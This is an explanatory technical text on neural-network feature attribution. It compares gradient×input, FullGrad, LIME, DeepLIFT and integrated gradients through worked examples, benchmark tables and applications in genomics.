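For some networks, the slope at the input is enough for a comparison with zero. Take a ReLU network with no bias terms and multiply its input by a positive number k. Every weighted sum in the first layer is then k times as large. The ReLU preserves the factor, since max(0, kz) = k · max(0, z), and so do the later layers. The logit therefore satisfies

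F(kx) = kF(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to k and then setting k to 1 gives

the sum over i of xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ = F(x)

This is Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. Since F(0) = 0 in such a network, the gradient×input scores add up exactly to the difference between the outputs at x and at zero.

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) goes further and proves that the gradient of a bias-free network is the same everywhere on the straight line from zero to the input, except possibly at zero. Gradient×input therefore equals integrated gradients with a reference of zero, but needs only one gradient computation instead of a hundred or so. The result also covers networks with max pooling, a layer that keeps the largest of several unit outputs, but not sigmoid or softplus units. For a function with F(kx) = k^d · F(x), one must divide the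 scores by d. This corrects the earlier example of x², where d is 2 and gradient×input was twice the true difference.

The clipped unit could not flatten out at x = 1 without its two biases. Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without biases to find out what networks lose without them. They measured top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes) and the average relative difference between gradient×input and integrated gradients.

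| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Difference between methods, with biases | Difference between methods, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points. The small differences remaining in the last column come from approximating integrated gradients numerically. In the ordinary networks, though, the two methods gave such different results that gradient×input was no substitute for integrated gradients.

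The function max(x₁, x₂) is a useful test of how much the theorem achieves. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn write it as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which needs no bias. At (3, 2) the partial derivatives are 1 and 0, so gradient×input gives x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of 0. The scores sum to the output, 3, as the theorem requires.

But suppose we want to know why the output at (3, 2) is 3 rather than 5, as it would be at (3, 5). Only x₂ differs between the two inputs, so sensitivity requires a non-zero score for x₂. Gradient×input gives it zero because the output doesn't change with x₂ until x₂ exceeds 3. Removing the biases prevents saturation along the line from zero to the input, but not in other directions, so a user who wants a different comparison still needs another method. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their method implicitly uses a reference of zero and that other references may suit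 some tasks better.

Even with zero as the reference input, attributions that add up to the correct total may not divide it sensibly. For max(x₁, x₂), x₁ gets all the credit at (3, 2.99) and none at (2.99, 3). At a tie such as (1, 1), the partial derivatives don't exist. Software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, which gives the whole score to x₂ if the function is written as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and to x₁ if it is written as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁.

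### Giving the remainder to the biases

Another way to do without a chosen reference is to keep the biases and give them scores of their own. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call their version FullGrad. If every input and every bias in a ReLU network is multiplied by k, the output is k times as large, so Euler's theorem applies to the inputs and biases together:

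F(x) = the sum over i of xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ + the sum over j of bⱼ · ∂F/∂bⱼ

The first sum adds up the gradient×input scores, and the second is exactly what they leave out. In the clipped unit, the two biases are the 1 outside the ReLU and the 1 inside it.

| x | f(x) | Score of x | Score of outer bias | Score of inner bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

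At x = 2, the outer bias gets the whole output and x still gets nothing. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer this method to using a reference input because its scores don't depend on the choice of reference. But the scores don't explain why the output is 1 rather than 0. Between x = 0 and x = 2, only the inner bias's score changes, from −1 to 0, even though the bias itself stays the same and only x changes.

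The bias scores are more informative in an image classifier. In a convolutional layer they form a map with the same layout as the image, and FullGrad adds these maps to the gradient×input map after taking absolute values and rescaling them. The heatmap's values no longer sum to the output, but it did well in two ablation tests. When Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out the lowest-scored pixels, the output of a VGG-16 network changed less with FullGrad than with the other methods they tried, including integrated gradients. When they removed the highest-scored pixels and retrained a classifier on what was left, accuracy fell the most with FullGrad. They found that the best way to process the maps depended on the test and the data set. In a task of turning a handwritten 8 into a 3, FullGrad worked better without the absolute values.

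### Can one list of scores do both jobs?

Srinivas and Fleuret also offer a proof that one score per feature can't, in general, serve as both a local and a global attribution. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function with a fixed set of coefficients and bias within each region. Their local requirement, weak dependence, is that the scores within a region depend only on the coefficients and bias, not on where the input lies in the region. Their global requirement is a looser form of completeness, in which the output can be computed from the scores and the input, or the difference between the outputs at the input and the reference can be computed from the scores at both.

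The proof is a counting argument. With n features, the linear function in a region has n coefficients and one bias, but an attribution has only n scores. Two different linear functions must therefore share the same scores, so the scores can't be used to tell which one produced the output. This assumes that the scores vary continuously with the coefficients and the bias, since otherwise one could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits. No practical method does that, so the assumption hardly weakens the result. Bias-free networks are an exception because their n coefficients fit into n scores. Linear models compared with a reference input are another, because the bias cancels when one output is subtracted from the other.

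Srinivas and Fleuret use the result to criticise integrated gradients. In their example, the function is x₁ + 3x₂ when neither feature exceeds 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both do, and 0 otherwise. The reference is (0, 0).

| Input | Output | Integrated gradients, x₁ | Integrated gradients, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 10 | 6 |

At all three inputs the output responds three times as strongly to x₁ as to x₂, yet x₁ has the higher score only at (4, 4). They find this counterintuitive, and the scores would be wrong if they were meant to describe small changes. The result for (1.5, 1.5) is reasonable as a comparison with (0, 0), because the output rises to 4 before the features pass 1, and x₂ supplies 3 of that 4. The example therefore illustrates the difference between local and global attribution better than it shows a fault in integrated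 gradients.

### Local surrogate models

Some methods use information beyond the gradient without requiring a reference input from the user. The best known is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME creates many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the scores.

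Sundararajan and colleagues object that LIME doesn't guarantee sensitivity, because the altered copies may all lie in the flat region. If the copies in the clipped unit ranged from x = 1.5 to x = 2.5, every output would be 1 and the fitted coefficient would be 0. That result would be correct by Ribeiro and colleagues' standard, which requires the surrogate to match the model only near the input.

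In practice, however, LIME makes larger changes than this for text and images, deleting whole words or turning whole patches of the image grey. Changes this large can escape a flat region, as setting x to zero would in the clipped unit. But grey is a replacement value, so LIME compares the photograph with partly grey versions of it, and its implicit reference input is a uniformly grey image.

The weighting can bring the problem back. Suppose LIME uses all four combinations of present and absent features for the redundant pair at (1, 1). It weights the unaltered input 1, each copy with one feature missing r, and the copy with both missing r². The best-fitting linear model then gives each feature a coefficient of r/(1 + r). With equal weights (r = 1), each feature gets 0.5, half of the output. With r = 0.1 each gets about 0.09, and with r = 0.01 about 0.01. Only the copy with both features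 missing has a different output, and its influence on the fit shrinks as LIME gives more weight to nearby copies.

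## How DeepLIFT compares activations with a reference

DeepLIFT needs only one extra run of the network, on the reference input, while LIME needs many. DeepLIFT subtracts each unit's output, or activation, in that run from its activation on the actual input, and uses these differences in place of derivatives.

### Differences and multipliers

The user picks a reference input, runs the network on it and on the actual input, and stores every unit's activation from both runs. If a unit has activation t on the actual input and t⁰ on the reference, its difference from reference is Δt = t − t⁰.

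DeepLIFT divides Δt among the units x₁, …, xₙ that feed into t. If C(xᵢ, t) is the contribution of xᵢ, the contributions must satisfy

the sum over i of C(xᵢ, t) = Δt

Shrikumar and colleagues call this summation-to-delta. When t is the network's output and the xᵢ are its input features, it is the same as completeness.

To pass contributions back through several layers, the method converts each one into a rate, called a multiplier:

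m(x, t) = C(x, t)/Δx

A partial derivative is the same kind of rate for an infinitesimal change. Multipliers also combine in the way that partial derivatives do. If the features feed into units y₁, y₂ and so on, which feed into z, then

m(xᵢ, z) = the sum over j of m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, z)

DeepLIFT adopts the chain rule for multipliers as a definition, whereas the chain rule for derivatives is a theorem. This definition preserves the total, because multiplying both sides by Δxᵢ and summing over i turns the right-hand side into the sum over j of Δyⱼ · m(yⱼ, z), which is Δz. With this rule, one backward pass gives a multiplier for every feature, and a feature's score is its multiplier times its difference from reference.

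Two rules supply the multipliers for single steps. The Linear rule covers weighted sums and uses the weight as the multiplier. The bias drops out because it is the same in both runs. The Rescale rule covers functions of a single number, such as the ReLU and the sigmoid. For y = f(z) it sets

m(z, y) = Δy/Δz

which is the average slope of f between the reference value and the actual value. If Δz is close to zero the division becomes unstable, so the software uses the ordinary derivative instead. The source code of Captum, an attribution library for the PyTorch framework, shows how small the change to backpropagation is: the forward computation stays as it was, and the ratio replaces the slope on the way back.

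### The redundant pair and the threshold unit

In the redundant pair, h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂) and y = 1 − h, every gradient at (1, 1) is zero. With (0, 0) as the reference input, the two runs give these values:

| Quantity | At (0, 0) | At (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| i₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z = 1 − i₁ − i₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = ReLU(z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

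The multiplier from either feature to z is −1, from z to h it is (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, and from h to y it is −1. Their product is 0.5, and each feature has changed by 1, so each gets a score of 0.5. The scores add up to the change in the output. The ReLU's slope at z = −1 is 0, but its average slope between z = 1 and z = −1 is 0.5.

The same rule removes the jump in the score of x for the threshold unit max(0, x − 10). When x rises from a reference of 0 to 10.01, the weighted sum rises from −10 to 0.01 and the output rises from 0 to 0.01. The multiplier is 0.01/10.01, or about 0.001, so the score of x is 0.01 instead of the 10.01 that gradient×input gives.

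Rescale and gradient×input sometimes give the same scores. In a ReLU network without biases, a zero reference input makes every weighted sum zero, so Δy/Δz is ReLU(z)/z, which is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, the same as the slope. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, state the result more broadly, for a zero reference and any activation function that passes through the origin. The redundant pair is a counterexample to this broader claim. Its ReLU passes through the origin and its reference is zero, but its biases make the scores 0.5 under one method and 0 under the other.

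### Evidence that cancels

Rescale can still hide a feature. Shrikumar and colleagues build min(i₁, i₂) from one ReLU:

h = ReLU(i₁ − i₂), o = i₁ − h

At (5, 2), with reference (0, 0), h is 3 and the output o is 2. The ReLU's multiplier is 3/3 = 1, so i₁ contributes 5 to h and i₂ contributes −2. Since h is subtracted in the output, i₁'s total contribution is 5 − 5 = 0 and i₂'s is 2. DeepLIFT therefore attributes the whole output to the smaller feature, although setting either feature to 0 would make the output 0.

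Their remedy, the RevealCancel rule, handles positive and negative contributions to a unit separately. Here the positive part is 5 and the negative part is −2. The rule measures the effect of adding the positive part first, then the effect of adding it after the negative part, and averages the two:

½[ReLU(5) − ReLU(0)] + ½[ReLU(3) − ReLU(−2)] = 2.5 + 1.5 = 4

The same calculation for the negative part gives −1. The contributions to the output are then 5 − 4 = 1 for i₁ and 1 for i₂, an equal split. (Averaging over orders in this way is a small case of the Shapley value, a formula from game theory.)

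Integrated gradients also gives everything to the smaller feature. Sundararajan and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either this answer or the equal split, since the smaller feature limits the output.

RevealCancel can also assign scores to noise. Suppose a unit computes max(0, a − c − 10), with a = 12, c = 5 and a reference of zero. The unit doesn't fire, so Rescale gives both features 0. RevealCancel gives them 1 and −1, because a alone would have made the unit fire. These scores are useful if c really suppresses the unit, but misleading if both values are noise. For this reason, Shrikumar and colleagues sometimes prefer Rescale.

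### Logits and class scores

Under either rule, squashing at the output can distort comparisons between predictions. For example, suppose a sigmoid output has logit x₁ + x₂ and the reference is (0, 0), where the output is 0.5. At (50, 0) the output is almost exactly 1, and x₁ gets a score of 0.5. At (100, 100) the output is again almost 1, but the two features share the increase of 0.5 and get 0.25 each. The contribution of x₁ to the logit has doubled while its score has halved. For this reason, Shrikumar and colleagues compute scores for the logit instead of the final output.

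When contributions are calculated for the logits, a feature that raises the logit of every class by 3 gets a contribution of 3 for each class, even though it has no effect on the softmax outputs. DeepLIFT corrects this by subtracting the feature's average contribution over all classes. Contributions of 3, 3 and 3 become 0, 0 and 0, and contributions of 4, 1 and 1 become 2, −1 and −1.

### Turning one digit into another

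Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT on MNIST by erasing pixels to turn one digit into another, for example an 8 into a 3. They scored every pixel for both classes, subtracted the score for 3 from the score for 8, and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels (20% of the image). They measured success by the rise in the log-odds of the new class against the old one, over 1,000 test images. The reference input was all zeros, the background of the images, so erasing a pixel set it to its reference value.

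On MNIST, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel did best among the backpropagation-based methods. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale on various layers made the results worse. In the same test, integrated gradients did about as well as gradient×input, which suggests that saturation is uncommon on MNIST. Averaging over 10 steps instead of 5 made little difference to integrated gradients, so a coarse approximation is unlikely to explain the similarity. DeepLIFT's advantage on MNIST therefore seems to come from separating positive and negative contributions, and is weak evidence that comparing activations with a reference helps on its own.

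### Finding motifs in simulated DNA

The second experiment is closer to how people now use DeepLIFT. Certain proteins regulate genes by binding to short patterns of DNA letters, called motifs. Shrikumar and colleagues generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies each of the motifs for two such proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's and a quarter neither. A small convolutional network learned to make three yes-or-no predictions about each sequence: whether GATA1's motif was present, whether TAL1's was, and whether both were.

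The network received each DNA letter as four numbers, a 1 for the letter present and a 0 for each of the other three. At every position, the reference input had the frequencies of A, C, G and T in the random background, which were 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Gradient×input used the same reference to keep the comparison fair.

"Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" took the five stretches of each sequence that best matched each motif and compared the strength of each match with the total score of its letters. A good method should give TAL1 matches high scores for the TAL1 task and low scores for the GATA1 task, and stronger matches should score higher. With gradient×input, as with the threshold unit, scores rose sharply at a certain match strength and differed little above it, so some weak matches scored far too high.

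Asking whether both motifs are present resembles computing min(i₁, i₂), because the answer is yes only if each one is there. For this question, gradient×input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a total score of zero or less even when both motifs were present, but RevealCancel never did. However, RevealCancel was noisy when applied throughout the network. The best version used Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the last layer.

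This experiment is better evidence for DeepLIFT than the MNIST digits are, because the researchers planted the motifs and knew where they were. But they chose the mixture of rules after comparing variants on the same simulation, and a different choice had done better on MNIST. Few users run that mixture. Of the six software packages that Koenen and Wright compared, only the original one and their own offer RevealCancel.

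### One function, two sets of scores

The main objection to DeepLIFT is that its scores depend on how a network computes its function. Sundararajan and colleagues require implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions. Their counterexample is the pair

F₁ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

F₂ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two formulas could differ only where x₁ is below 1, and both outputs are 0 there, so F₁ and F₂ are the same function. The output is 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0).

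In F₁, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 0.5. The two features contribute 3 and −1 to that input, so their scores are 1.5 and −0.5. F₂ subtracts the 1 inside the inner ReLU, so x₁ contributes only 2. The input to the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the scores are 2 and −1.

| Method | F₁ | F₂ |
|---|---|---|
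| DeepLIFT with Rescale | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |

Both pairs of DeepLIFT scores add up to 1, so summation-to-delta can't show which pair is right. The threshold shrinks the scores of both features in F₁ but only the score of x₁ in F₂.

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule, which does not hold for finite differences in general. It does hold along a single chain, where Δh cancels: (Δy/Δh) · (Δh/Δx) = Δy/Δx. But when a unit has several inputs that change by a finite amount at once, there are many ways to divide the effect among them. DeepLIFT's division depends on how the network breaks the function into steps, whereas the partial derivative with respect to each input does not.

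RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, but it isn't invariant either. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (5, 2), it gives the scores 4 and −1 worked out above. Adding a linear layer that computes x₁ − x₂ before the ReLU doesn't change the function, but the rule then treats the difference as one positive contribution of 3, and the scores become 5 and −2.

How much this discrepancy matters depends on what the scores are for. Where a network subtracts a constant is irrelevant to someone who wants to know how the prediction depends on the input, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training may arrive at either version by chance. A researcher studying the internal computation of a particular network, however, might accept different scores for networks that compute the same function in different ways. The counterexample proves that the discrepancy can occur, but it doesn't show how large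 it is in trained networks.

### Speed, and use in genomics

The practical argument for DeepLIFT is that it takes little computation. Once the activations are stored, it needs a single backward pass, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues report that integrated gradients usually takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. The difference shrinks when users average the scores over several reference inputs, a variant called DeepSHAP or DeepLIFT/SHAP. The `deep_lift_shap` function in tangermeme, a toolkit for interpreting genomic models (Schreiber, 2026), uses 20 shuffled copies of each DNA sequence as references by default.

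DeepLIFT has lasted in genomics. Liu, Jessa and colleagues (2026), in *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development*, measured which parts of the genome are open to binding proteins in 817,740 human fetal cells. They trained convolutional networks to predict this openness from 2,114 letters of DNA, and kept 945 networks, five for each of 189 cell types. DeepLIFT scored every letter, and a second program grouped the high-scoring stretches into 508 motifs, 493 of which raised the predicted openness. In a stretch of DNA active in red blood cell precursors, the scores highlighted two GATA-family motifs, which fits GATA1's known role in making red blood cells. Anshul Kundaje, one of DeepLIFT's inventors, is a co-author, but other groups also use the method.

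Researchers can also use the scores to find a model's mistakes. The networks in that atlas follow the design in the preprint *ChromBPNet*. Early versions of the model had partly learned the cutting preferences of the enzyme used in the experiments. DeepLIFT scores helped reveal this, and the researchers redesigned the model to separate the enzyme's effect from the biology. They also examined a one-letter mutation in a patient with a severe developmental disorder. The model predicted that the mutation would reduce openness by 40%, and the scores suggested that it created a new binding site for a protein that represses genes. In mouse embryos, the mutation abolished the activity of that stretch of DNA in the forebrain and hindbrain. This confirms the predicted loss, but not the cause suggested by the scores.

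A DeepLIFT implementation can produce incorrect attributions without any sign in the heatmap. According to tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, most implementations keep a list of nonlinear operations whose slopes they replace, and the attributions are incorrect if the network uses an operation missing from the list. Checking summation-to-delta, the requirement that the scores add up to the change in output, can help detect such errors. Passing this check does not prove the attributions are correct, as F₁ and F₂ show.

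Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) report a less favourable result in *Position*, where they compared five attribution methods on three large DNA models. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed more closely than any other pair on the 20 most important letters, with an average overlap of 0.494 (shared letters divided by all letters on either list). Two lists of 20 with that overlap share about 13 letters, although Zhou and colleagues read the figure as agreement on fewer than half of the important positions.

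They also ran an ablation test on one of the models, using sequences that bind the protein CTCF, which they had chosen as an easy case. Masking the letters that DeepLIFT ranked highest lowered the prediction more slowly than masking those chosen by integrated gradients, LIME or a method that mutates each letter in turn. The models' architectures may be part of the reason. One of the three is a transformer and another is a hybrid design, and transformers multiply activations by one another, which neither the Linear rule nor the Rescale rule covers. Such failures may often go unnoticed, because 86% of the 3,575 genomics papers that Zhou and colleagues surveyed used only one interpretation method.

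## How integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients in 2016. The method uses ordinary derivatives, so it avoids DeepLIFT's dependence on how the network is implemented. It deals with saturation by averaging these derivatives over all the points between the reference input and the actual input, including those where the output is still changing.

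### Deriving the formula

Let x be the input and x′ the reference input. Every point on the straight line between them has the form x′ + α(x − x′), where α goes from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. Along this line the output is a function of α alone:

g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′))

so g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). With a black image as x′, this is the curve that flattened early for GoogleNet.

As α goes from 0 to 1, feature i moves from xᵢ′ to xᵢ at a constant rate of xᵢ − xᵢ′. By the chain rule, the slope of g is

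dg/dα = the sum over i of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

where each partial derivative is the one at the point x′ + α(x − x′). Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left side becomes g(1) − g(0). On the right, xᵢ − xᵢ′ does not depend on α and can move outside the integral:

F(x) − F(x′) = the sum over i of (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα

The right side has one term per feature, and integrated gradients uses that term as the feature's score:

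score of feature i = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα

The equation before it is completeness, so the derivation is also the proof that the scores add up to the difference in output. Sensitivity follows in two lines:

1. If x and x′ differ only in feature i, then xⱼ − xⱼ′ is zero for every other feature j, and so is its score.
2. By completeness, the score of feature i is then F(x) − F(x′), which is non-zero if the outputs differ.

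The dummy property holds too, because a feature that the function ignores has a partial derivative of zero at every point on the line.

### The factor in front of the integral

An integral from 0 to 1 is an average, so the score is the feature's average gradient along the line times the feature's change from the reference to the input. Gradient×input has the same form but uses the gradient at the input instead of the average. For F(x) = x², as x goes from 0 to 3, the gradient rises steadily from 0 to 6. Its average is 3, so the score is 9, which equals the change in output. Gradient×input gives 18.

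*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) explains the factor xᵢ − xᵢ′ as the derivative of the path with respect to α, which is how it entered the calculation above. The factor also converts each average gradient, which is a change in output per unit of the feature, into an amount of output. Without this conversion, the scores for a patient's age and blood pressure would have different units and couldn't be added.

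Captum can leave the factor out, and its documentation calls the result a local attribution. This is still the average gradient over the whole line, though, so it doesn't show how the output responds to small changes at the input.

### The smoothness condition

For the fundamental theorem of calculus to apply, Sundararajan and colleagues require F to be continuous everywhere and its partial derivatives to be discontinuous only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. Networks built from sigmoids, ReLUs and pooling layers meet this condition. A ReLU network has corners where its units switch on or off, but no jumps, so along the line g consists of finitely many straight pieces joined end to end. The theorem holds on each piece, and the changes over the pieces add up to the total change in g.

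The proof doesn't hold for a function with jumps. For example, a function that is 0 below x = 1 and 1 from x = 1 onward has a slope of 0 on both sides of the jump. If we compare x = 2 with a reference of x = 0, integrated gradients gives x a score of 0, although the output rises by 1. A network that rounds its values internally can have this problem.

If the line runs along a corner of the function, the scores can depend on how the function is written, as they did for gradient×input. For example, max(x₁, x₂) has a tie at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Exact ties along a whole line are rare in most data, but they can arise when a max pooling layer covers an area of uniform colour.

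### Cases worked by hand

For the clipped unit f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with an input of 2 and a reference of 0, the points on the line are 2α, where α runs from 0 to 1. The slope is 1 in the first half of the line, where 2α is below 1, and 0 in the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the feature moved by 2, so its score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full change in output.

For a function of one feature, completeness alone determines this answer. The redundant pair, min(i₁ + i₂, 1), is a better test because the output has to be divided between two features. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both features equal α, so their sum is 2α. Both partial derivatives are 1 until α = 0.5 and 0 afterwards, so each feature gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. With ten redundant features, the output stops rising at α = 0.1 and each feature gets 0.1, whereas removing features one at a time gave all of them zero.

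The product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) had the opposite problem, since each feature got credit for the whole output when we scored it by removal. Both partial derivatives at (α, α) equal α, which averages 0.5 as α goes from 0 to 1, so each feature again gets 0.5.

The last case is the pair of equivalent networks for which DeepLIFT gave different scores:

F₁ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

F₂ = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

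The line from the reference (0, 0) to the input (3, 1) consists of the points (3α, α). In F₁ the outer ReLU receives 3α − 1 − α = 2α − 1, which is positive only in the second half of the line. In F₂ the inner ReLU is off until α = 1/3. After that the outer ReLU receives (3α − 1) − α, which is also 2α − 1. Both networks therefore have a gradient of (0, 0) in the first half of the line and (1, −1) in the second.

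| Feature | Distance moved | Average gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₂ | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The scores add up to 1, the output at (3, 1). Here the flat stretch is near the reference rather than the input, so gradient×input errs in the other direction, with scores of 3 and −1.

Integrated gradients can still give a score of zero to a feature that matters. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) applies the chain rule through the hidden layers to score each route from a feature to the output separately. One of its toy networks computes a + b − ab. At (1, 2), with a reference of (0, 0), a contributes 1 by the direct route and −1 through the product, so its integrated gradient is 0. Yet setting a to zero would raise the output from 1 to 2. The scores still satisfy completeness because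 b's score of 1 accounts for the whole output.

### Replacing the integral with a sum

Nobody can write down the integral for a large network, so software approximates it with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps and use the gradient at the end of each step:

score of feature i ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · (1/m) · the sum over k = 1, …, m of ∂F/∂xᵢ at α = k/m

Each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. If m = 1, the gradient is computed only at the input itself, so the formula reduces to gradient×input when the reference is zero.

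The smooth curve f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x), whose true score between x = 0 and x = 1 is 0.993, shows how the approximation improves. The table compares the right-endpoint rule above with the midpoint rule, which uses the gradient in the middle of each step, and the trapezoidal rule, which averages the gradients at each step's two ends.

| Steps | Right endpoint | Midpoint | Trapezoidal |
|---|---|---|---|
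| 1 | 0.034 | 0.410 | 2.517 |
| 10 | 0.766 | 0.983 | 1.014 |
| 100 | 0.969 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

The right-endpoint rule always underestimates the total here because the slope keeps falling, so each step ends at its flattest point. The same happens with any function that levels off steadily towards the input. The midpoint rule is more accurate with 10 steps than the right-endpoint rule is with 100.

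The error of the right-endpoint rule shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of steps. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a bound of Ld²/(2m), where d is the length of the line and L is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes along it. On the smooth curve, L is 25 and d is 1, so the bound for 100 steps is 0.125, about five times the actual error.

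The midpoint rule's error shrinks in proportion to 1/m². *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) confirmed this on a function with a known exact answer, where the relative error fell from 0.004 with 5 steps to 0.0000011 with 300. But this faster rate requires a gradient that changes smoothly, and in a ReLU network the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. A step that contains a jump can contribute an error proportional to 1/m, whichever of the three rules the software uses.

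Captum's default is Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which uses unevenly spaced points with unequal weights. With m points, it integrates every polynomial of degree up to 2m − 1 exactly. On the smooth curve, three points give 0.989.

Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this exactness in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, where they built a network for graph data, such as molecules, entirely from polynomials. Eight points were enough to compute the scores exactly, apart from rounding. Compared with a standard network of the same design, average accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on four of five data sets and rose on the fifth. As with the bias-free networks, users have to choose the architecture with attribution in mind. The guarantee doesn't cover softmax scores or networks with ReLUs.

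### Checking the sum

Completeness can be used to check the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to add up the scores, compare the total with F(x) − F(x′), and increase the number of steps if the two don't roughly match. The comparison requires the network's outputs at x and x′, but not a known correct attribution. To decide how large a mismatch is acceptable, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests comparing it with the size of the output.

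The check can miss errors in the individual scores, because errors of opposite sign cancel. Feng and colleagues prove that the mismatch equals the error in integrating the total slope of the output along the line, so it is the sum of the errors in the individual scores.

A worked example in Captum's *Integrated Gradients* happens to show this. It applies the method to F₂ at (5, 2) with 100 steps.

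| | Exact score | Computed score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3.3333 | 3.3428 | 0.0095 |
| x₂ | −1.3333 | −1.3371 | −0.0038 |
| Total | 2 | 2.0057 | 0.0057 |

The error in x₁ is larger than the mismatch in the total. Both errors are tiny in this case, but large errors can also cancel in the total. For x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1) with a reference of (0, 0), the correct scores are 1 and −1. A single right-endpoint step gives 2 and −2, which are twice the correct size but still pass the check because they also add up to 0.

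A second run with more steps can catch such errors. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains models of the Earth's atmosphere, reports both the mismatch and the correlation between the scores computed with m and with 2m steps. Comparing the scores themselves is safer than relying on their correlation. In the last example, doubling the steps changes the scores from 2 and −2 to 1.5 and −1.5. The two lists correlate perfectly because both scores shrank in the same proportion, but the values have not settled.

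The check also can't detect too few steps if a method forces the scores to add up. *IG-Lens* (2026) splits a transformer's output probability among its layers. It credits each small step with the observed change in the probability instead of the gradient times the step length, so the total is correct for any number of steps.

### How many steps are enough

Sundararajan and colleagues reported in 2017 that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the total within 5% of its target. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. On the smooth curve, the right-endpoint rule first comes within 5% at 50 steps, and the midpoint rule does so at 5.

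Captum uses 50 points by default, which is near the lower end of that range. The tutorial for TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, repeats the range of 20 to 300 but warns that an accurate result can take thousands. It uses 240 steps for a photograph of a fireboat and 55 for one of a panda.

Recent work suggests that the defaults are often too low for language models. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) measured the mismatch at nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps. For the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, the mismatch hardly changed after about 500 steps, but the Qwen model converged more slowly, and the experiments used 1,000 steps for it. A likely reason is that a language model's output can change abruptly along the line. If most of the change happens within a hundredth of the line, at most one of 50 evenly spaced points falls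 in that stretch.

The number of points required can also vary between comparisons within one model. *XU-RS* (2026) compared a prompt with 128 reference inputs, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. The final calculation took 73,216 gradient computations, compared with 262,144 if every reference had used 2,048 points. This total excludes the earlier runs and checks, and measuring any loss of accuracy would require a run at 2,048 points for every reference.

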